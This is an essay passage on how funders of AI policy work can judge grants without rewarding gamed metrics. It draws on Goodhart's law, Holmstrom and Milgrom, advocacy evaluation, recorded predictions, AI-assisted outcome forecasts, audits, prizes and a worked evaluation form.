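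Campbell also noted that people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its voting statistics, although the voting statistics had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money while the census had until recently decided very little. A funder can expect grantees to report meetings fairly honestly while it reads the figures only out of interest, and less honestly once it uses them to choose whom to fund.

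*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Suppose press mentions roughly track usefulness for 99 out of 100 reports, but the last report makes a wild claim and gets 50 times as much coverage as any other. A funder who rewards the most-mentioned report will pick that one, and other grantees will learn to make wild claims.

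### Why rewarding one task can spoil another

Even grantees who never cheat can respond badly to a measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how strongly an employer should reward a task it can measure when the same person also does a task it cannot measure.

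Suppose a think tank writes reports, which its funder can count, and advises officials in private, which its funder cannot. An extra week on reports does 30 units of good and an extra week of advice does 50. If the funder can measure work on reports exactly, the best reward for an extra week of it is worth

30 − 50*d* units,

where *d* is the number of weeks of advice that the think tank gives up for each extra week on reports.

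| Weeks of advice lost per extra week on reports | Best reward per week on reports |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (reports lead to more advice) | 40 |
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −10 |

The best reward for reports can exceed their direct value if each one gets its author invited to the ministry. If reports mostly take time away from advice, the funder should pay nothing extra for them, or even discourage them. When the measurement is imprecise and the grantee dislikes risk, the best reward moves closer to zero.

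Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that fixed pay is the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker doesn't mind which task to do. Suppose the think tank's staff will happily work 40 weeks for a fixed grant, and that the good they do is 5 × √(weeks of advice × weeks on reports). If the funder asks for 20 weeks of each, they do 100 units of good. Any bonus for each report, however small, would move all their time to reports, and might persuade them to work another eight weeks. If it did, and a report takes four weeks, the number of reports would rise from 5 to 12 and the good would fall to zero.

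Real researchers care which task they do, so the shift would be less extreme. But a funder who pays a fixed grant and then counts reports at renewal is still paying a bonus for reports, and other funders may be too. As an alternative, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A funder could pay one group by results to maintain a database of AI incidents, and give another a fixed grant to advise the ministry.

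### What each count invites

In AI policy, each of the usual measures has a cheap route to a higher number.

| Measure | Cheap way to raise it | Work that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Split one study into four | Testing whether the proposal would work |
| Meetings | Visit offices with no say over the bill | Preparing for the meeting that matters |
| Media mentions | Make alarming predictions | Keeping the trust of cautious officials |
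| Citations | Swap citations with friendly institutes | Private memos and draft clauses |
| Laws passed | Support a bill that would pass anyway, or give up its enforcement powers to get it through | Winning staff and money for the regulator |

New York City's Local Law 144 gives reason to doubt even laws as a measure of impact, though a law is an outcome and not an output. In July 2023 the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of the software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must publish a summary of an independent audit each year and tell candidates about its use. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

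Some of the other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. An employer who treats the score as one factor among several can stay silent, so job applicants can't tell whether a silent employer is following the law or ignoring it.

Enforcement was also weak, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The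 department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so compliance may improve. But a funder who scored the campaign for this law on the day it passed would have recorded a complete success, before these enforcement problems could be seen.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt recommend that funders evaluate advocacy over the longest period they can. They contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong opposition, with the American tax reform of 1986, which later Congresses gradually undid. A funder who can't wait that long can still ask whether the advocates have a plausible plan for protecting what they won.

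### The opposite mistake

A funder who distrusts output counts may still expect visible results each year, and so stop funding groups whose progress is hard to see. Teles and Schmitt give the example of the slow persuasion and litigation that preceded the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that kept openly gay people out of the American armed forces. If funders had stopped paying for that work while the issue was off the agenda, nobody would have been ready when the politics changed.

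Suppose a well-prepared group has a 10% chance each year of a visible success, because political openings are rare. It has an 81% chance of going two years without one, so a funder who drops every group after two years without a visible success will drop about four out of five good ones. Even five such years are fairly weak evidence against a group. If the funder initially thought the group was equally likely to be a good one or one that would never succeed, the chance that it is good should fall only to about 37%.

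Some good work even looks like failure. Teles and Schmitt describe organisations that regularly lose young staff to more prominent ones. A staffing chart would show high turnover, but the training these organisations provide benefits the whole field.

### Written criteria or trained judgment

Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed after the main funders turned it down, wants those funders to publish weighted criteria and score every application against them. He previously refereed grants for homelessness services for five years. One of the scoring systems gave a rehousing programme up to eight points for providing the flats it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be counted, and the organisers published the results.

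Green-Lowe argues that published criteria reduce bias, because an evaluator who wants to favour a friend's project has to write down that it met a criterion it did not meet, and most people who work for charities dislike lying that openly. Published criteria also help applicants plan. He says he might not have built up his group at all if he had known in 2023 what its donors expected. Under his proposal, a funder could overrule the total score as long as it explained why.

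He criticizes academic-style policy papers most strongly. He thinks nobody has made clear who is supposed to read them, why those readers would act differently, or how that would make a catastrophe less likely. A funder can check that a paper exists and that people cite it, but can't answer his questions that way.

The funders he spoke to were sceptical of scoring. One grantmaker feared that advocacy groups scored on meetings would book hundreds of pointless ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Another manager there had once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think that grantmakers could mostly offer only best-guess judgments.

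Green-Lowe replied that a funder worried about pointless meetings can add a criterion for meeting quality, and can keep adding criteria until the total score roughly matches what the funder wants. Restaurants, for example, know what is on the food inspector's checklist, and they pass by washing the dishes. He also thinks that few grantees would bother to cheat on a five-page scoring sheet for a $1 million grant.

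The restaurant comparison is weaker than it looks. Clean dishes make food safer and a bed is what a homeless person needs, so those measures are part of the goal, but a meeting with a legislator's aide has no value in itself. And $1 million may be a think tank's entire annual budget, so it has a strong reason to study the scoring criteria. But vague criteria don't prevent gaming either, because applicants learn what grantmakers like by talking to them, and the best-connected applicants learn the most.

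Teles and Schmitt would focus on judging advocates rather than their results. They compare two American campaigns that had ample money and used similar methods. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. They suspect the difference may have been mainly luck. Tactics also stop working once everybody uses them, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls. In their view, an organisation's ability to notice when politics shifts and change course does last, and only evaluators who know the politics of the issue and have the trust of those involved can assess it. These evaluators would work like intelligence analysts, who learn from biased sources by knowing how each one is biased. Teles and Schmitt would judge a funder's whole portfolio over many years, since most of its grants will fail.

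This approach also relies on a proxy, reputation, which a group can improve by cultivating the insiders whom the evaluator is likely to ask. Teles and Schmitt warn that friends rate each other too generously and rivals too harshly. They say that conservative foundations have repeatedly proved the approach right, but give no figures. In *TASTE*, experienced AI safety researchers who compared research proposals agreed with each other barely more often than chance. People who have followed an organisation for years may do better, but testing this would require a written record of their judgments.

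Funders can combine the two approaches. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework that scores a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to aid expert judgment. An AI policy funder could likewise score whether an application names its intended reader, and have someone who knows the ministry judge the grantee's political skill.

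### Predictions that somebody can check

Before awarding a grant, a funder can ask the applicant to name the office that will act differently because of the research, and to say what that office would do without it. This answers Green-Lowe's complaint. Applicants can game the question by naming an official who has already decided to act, so the funder can phone the official first and ask what the office plans to do. The funder should also let grantees name a different office when politics changes, provided they do so before the decision.

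Recorded predictions attach a probability to the same claim. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows the table that Open Philanthropy's staff filled in for their grants, with a confidence level, an event, a date and a space for the result. The sample entry gives an 80% chance that an institute will hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by 1 July 2022.

By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743. Those 743 had a Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Staff were overconfident when they gave 90% or more, and a grantmaker who wants colleagues to approve a grant has a reason to give estimates that high.

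Staff planned to score many of the overdue predictions when the grant came up for renewal. Grants that went badly are less likely to reach that point, so staff may never score their predictions. For example, if 70% of the 743 scored predictions had come true but only 40% of the 602 unscored ones, the overall success rate would be 57%. A funder should score every prediction on its due date, whether or not it plans another grant.

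The easiest way to look accurate is to predict things the grantee controls, such as the publication of three reports. At least one prediction per grant should therefore be about what someone other than the grantee will do, both if the grant is made and if it is not.

### Testing for costly acts by outsiders

A think tank can cite another think tank's paper with almost no effort, but a regulator who assigns two inspectors to a problem takes them off other work, and so has a reason to check the research first. A funder could therefore give most credit when an outsider spends money or staff time, or takes a political risk, to act on the research.

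FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, tried such a test in the summer of 2026. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July. For each one, the company specified a costly, publicly documented act by outsiders that would show reliance on the project's work. The act had to happen by the end of 2028, and only work produced after 1 August 2026 counted. An AI forecaster then estimated the chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of what the project wanted, or all of it. The forecasts with no donation allowed for other funders stepping in. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

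| Project | What outsiders must do | Amount sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | $18,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
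| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Forethought | Two official documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Official proceedings cite journalism it supported, twice | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

A donor who wanted to back a likely success would choose Tarbell, although a donation there adds only three points. FutureSearch ranked its list by points added, which puts ControlAI first. Ranking by cost per point puts AI Safety Camp first. None of these rankings shows where money does the most good because, as FutureSearch acknowledges, 250 signatures and two adoptions of a training camp's outputs are not equally valuable.

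The forecasts with partial funding are more useful for judging marginal value. The first $250,000 to ControlAI raises its chance from 39% to 54%, at about $17,000 per percentage point. The other $750,000 adds 16 points at about $47,000 each.

The forecasts are uncertain by about as much as the gains they predict. FutureSearch gave a general AI agent, Claude Code, the same questions about three of the projects. For one of them, a laboratory developing ways to prove how an AI model was trained, the agent put the chance with no donation at 28%, while FutureSearch's forecaster put it at 11%. That 17-point gap is about as large as the 16 points the full $2.47 million was supposed to add. The agent had found that the laboratory's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel, which the forecaster had missed. On ControlAI the agent did worse, because it accepted the group's own count of supporters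 at face value. FutureSearch is confident in its forecaster because of the forecaster's record on thousands of other questions, but nobody can score these forecasts before the end of 2028.

FutureSearch's reasons for its forecasts show how much the test misses. Several organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, but companies rarely name such tools in public documents. The forecaster expected extra money to help Transluce pass mainly by promoting rules that make companies disclose which tools they use. Transluce could then pass without its tools becoming more useful. The AI Futures Project's best-known scenarios do not count because they came out before the cutoff. FutureSearch also left out projects that did not suit the question, such as the community space Mox and the debate show *Doom Debates*.

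Work to stop a bad rule would also do poorly, since success means an official does nothing. Training an adviser who gives good advice in 2031 would do poorly too. And some of the acts on the list carry little risk for the official, such as citing a memo on token taxes.

If funders rewarded grantees for getting outsiders to take costly actions, grantees would look for the qualifying outsiders who were easiest to persuade. FutureSearch excluded affiliated organisations from several of its tests, which helps. A funder could also require outsiders to pay for the action from their own budgets, since a ministry may be willing to pilot anything that a foundation pays for.

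### Audits, assessors and prizes

A funder who wants to know how its typical grant did should investigate a random sample of finished grants, whatever the grantees say about them. Auditing 5 of 50 grants at $40,000 each would cost $200,000, or 0.4% of the total if each grant was $1 million. Five audits are too few to estimate a success rate. If a fifth of all grants had changed a decision, five audits would miss all of them about a third of the time, but 20 audits over four years would almost always include at least one.

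Audits are worse at deterring exaggeration. Suppose a group can raise its chance of a $1 million renewal by 20 percentage points by exaggerating its influence, a gain worth $200,000 on average. If the funder audits one grant in ten and always catches the exaggeration, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to outweigh that gain. Groups may also start writing memos mainly for the auditor.

Campbell recommended evaluating programmes and never the people who run them, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to. Teles and Schmitt recommend nearly the reverse. A funder can combine the two approaches if it uses random audits only to learn which kinds of grants work, tells grantees so, and judges organisations separately when they reapply.

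Somebody other than the grantee and the grantmaker should do the auditing. A school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover that the contractors were teaching the answers. But independent assessors are hard to find in AI policy, where most people know each other. One published evaluation of ControlAI opens by disclosing that its authors overlap with ControlAI's staff, yet the AI agent in FutureSearch's comparison described it as independent. An assessor who hopes for more commissions also has a reason to please the funder. Drawing the assessor by lot from a list and paying a fixed fee reduces that problem. The assessor should also choose whom to interview.

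A funder that awards prizes for past work doesn't have to predict who will succeed. It waits until a rule has worked for two years, then pays the people responsible for it. Groups without savings can't wait that long, so prizes favour established ones. Prizes also give everyone involved a reason to claim the credit.

Prizes for results also reward gambling. Suppose a prize pays $10,000 per unit of good. A safe project that is sure to do 8 units of good earns $80,000. A risky project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and an 80% chance of doing nothing. On average it does no good but earns $100,000, because the prize doesn't penalize harm. Judges can reduce this incentive by asking what a well-informed person would have expected at the start, and giving nothing to projects that were reckless but lucky.

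### Credit for stopping

A group that finds its plan is failing usually has a strong incentive to continue, since stopping means returning the money and dismissing staff. Campbell blamed part of this on what he called the "overadvocacy trap", in which people exaggerate what a new programme will do to get it approved, and then fear an honest evaluation. He advised advocates to argue from the seriousness of the problem, and to commit to trying something else if the first attempt failed. Critics objected that nobody carries out a programme energetically after admitting that it may not work.

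Letting a group keep part of its unspent grant can make it easier for the group to admit that a project is no longer worth finishing. Suppose a group has spent half of a $1 million grant when it learns that the ministry has dropped the bill its research was meant to inform. If it may keep $150,000 to pay its staff while they plan something better, the funder gets back $350,000, which would buy 7 units of good elsewhere at a funding bar of $50,000 per unit. A group could abuse this by proposing a project that it expects to drop, so the funder and the group should agree in advance on the date and the event that would end the project.

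### A filled-in evaluation form

The form below is for an invented grant to an invented think tank. The funder and the grantee filled in the first two tables, except for the results, in January 2025. The assessor helped complete the rest in July 2026.

| Before payment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Grant | $400,000 over 18 months for work on a law requiring AI companies to report incidents |
| Who should act differently? | The four lawyers writing the digital ministry's AI bill |
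| What would they do without the grant? | Probably leave incidents for a later bill (a lawyer on the team confirmed this by phone) |
| Costly act that would show influence | The ministry asks for money to hire staff who will read the reports |
| Main way it could do harm | Companies stop looking for faults because reporting one exposes them to a fine |
| Record of quiet work | Grantee sends the assessor a dated note after each private meeting |
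| Stopping rule | No meeting with the lawyers by 30 June 2025: stop, keep three months' salaries, return the rest |
| Assessor | Retired legislative drafter, drawn by lot from five, fixed fee |

| Prediction | With grant | Without grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers meet the grantee by 30 June 2025 | 80% | 10% | True |
| Published bill requires incident reports by 31 March 2026 | 45% | 30% | True |
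| Ministry's budget includes staff to read them by 30 June 2026 | 20% | 15% | False |

| After the grant | Answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs (no credit) | 2 reports, 31 meetings, 14 media mentions |
| Evidence of influence | The bill exempts companies from fines for faults they report within 48 hours. The grantee's note of 3 March 2025 proposed this, and two of the lawyers said they got it from the grantee |
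| Best rival explanation | A neighbouring country passed a reporting law in September 2025, and the lawyers used it as a model |
| What would the bill say without the grant? | 10%: no reporting rule. 60%: a rule without the exemption. 30%: the same rule |
| Value if the regulator enforces the rule | 400 units with the exemption, 350 without: 0.1 × 400 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 units from the grant |
| Chance of enforcement | 20%, so the grant did about 14 units of good, at $28,600 each |
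| Value of another $400,000 for reports | Close to zero, because the text of the bill is settled |
| Better use of the next dollar | $150,000 to help the regulator make its case for staff. If this raises the chance of enforcement from 20% to 25%, it does 20 units of good, at $7,500 each |
| Decision | Do not renew. Invite a new proposal that names the finance ministry official who decides the regulator's budget |
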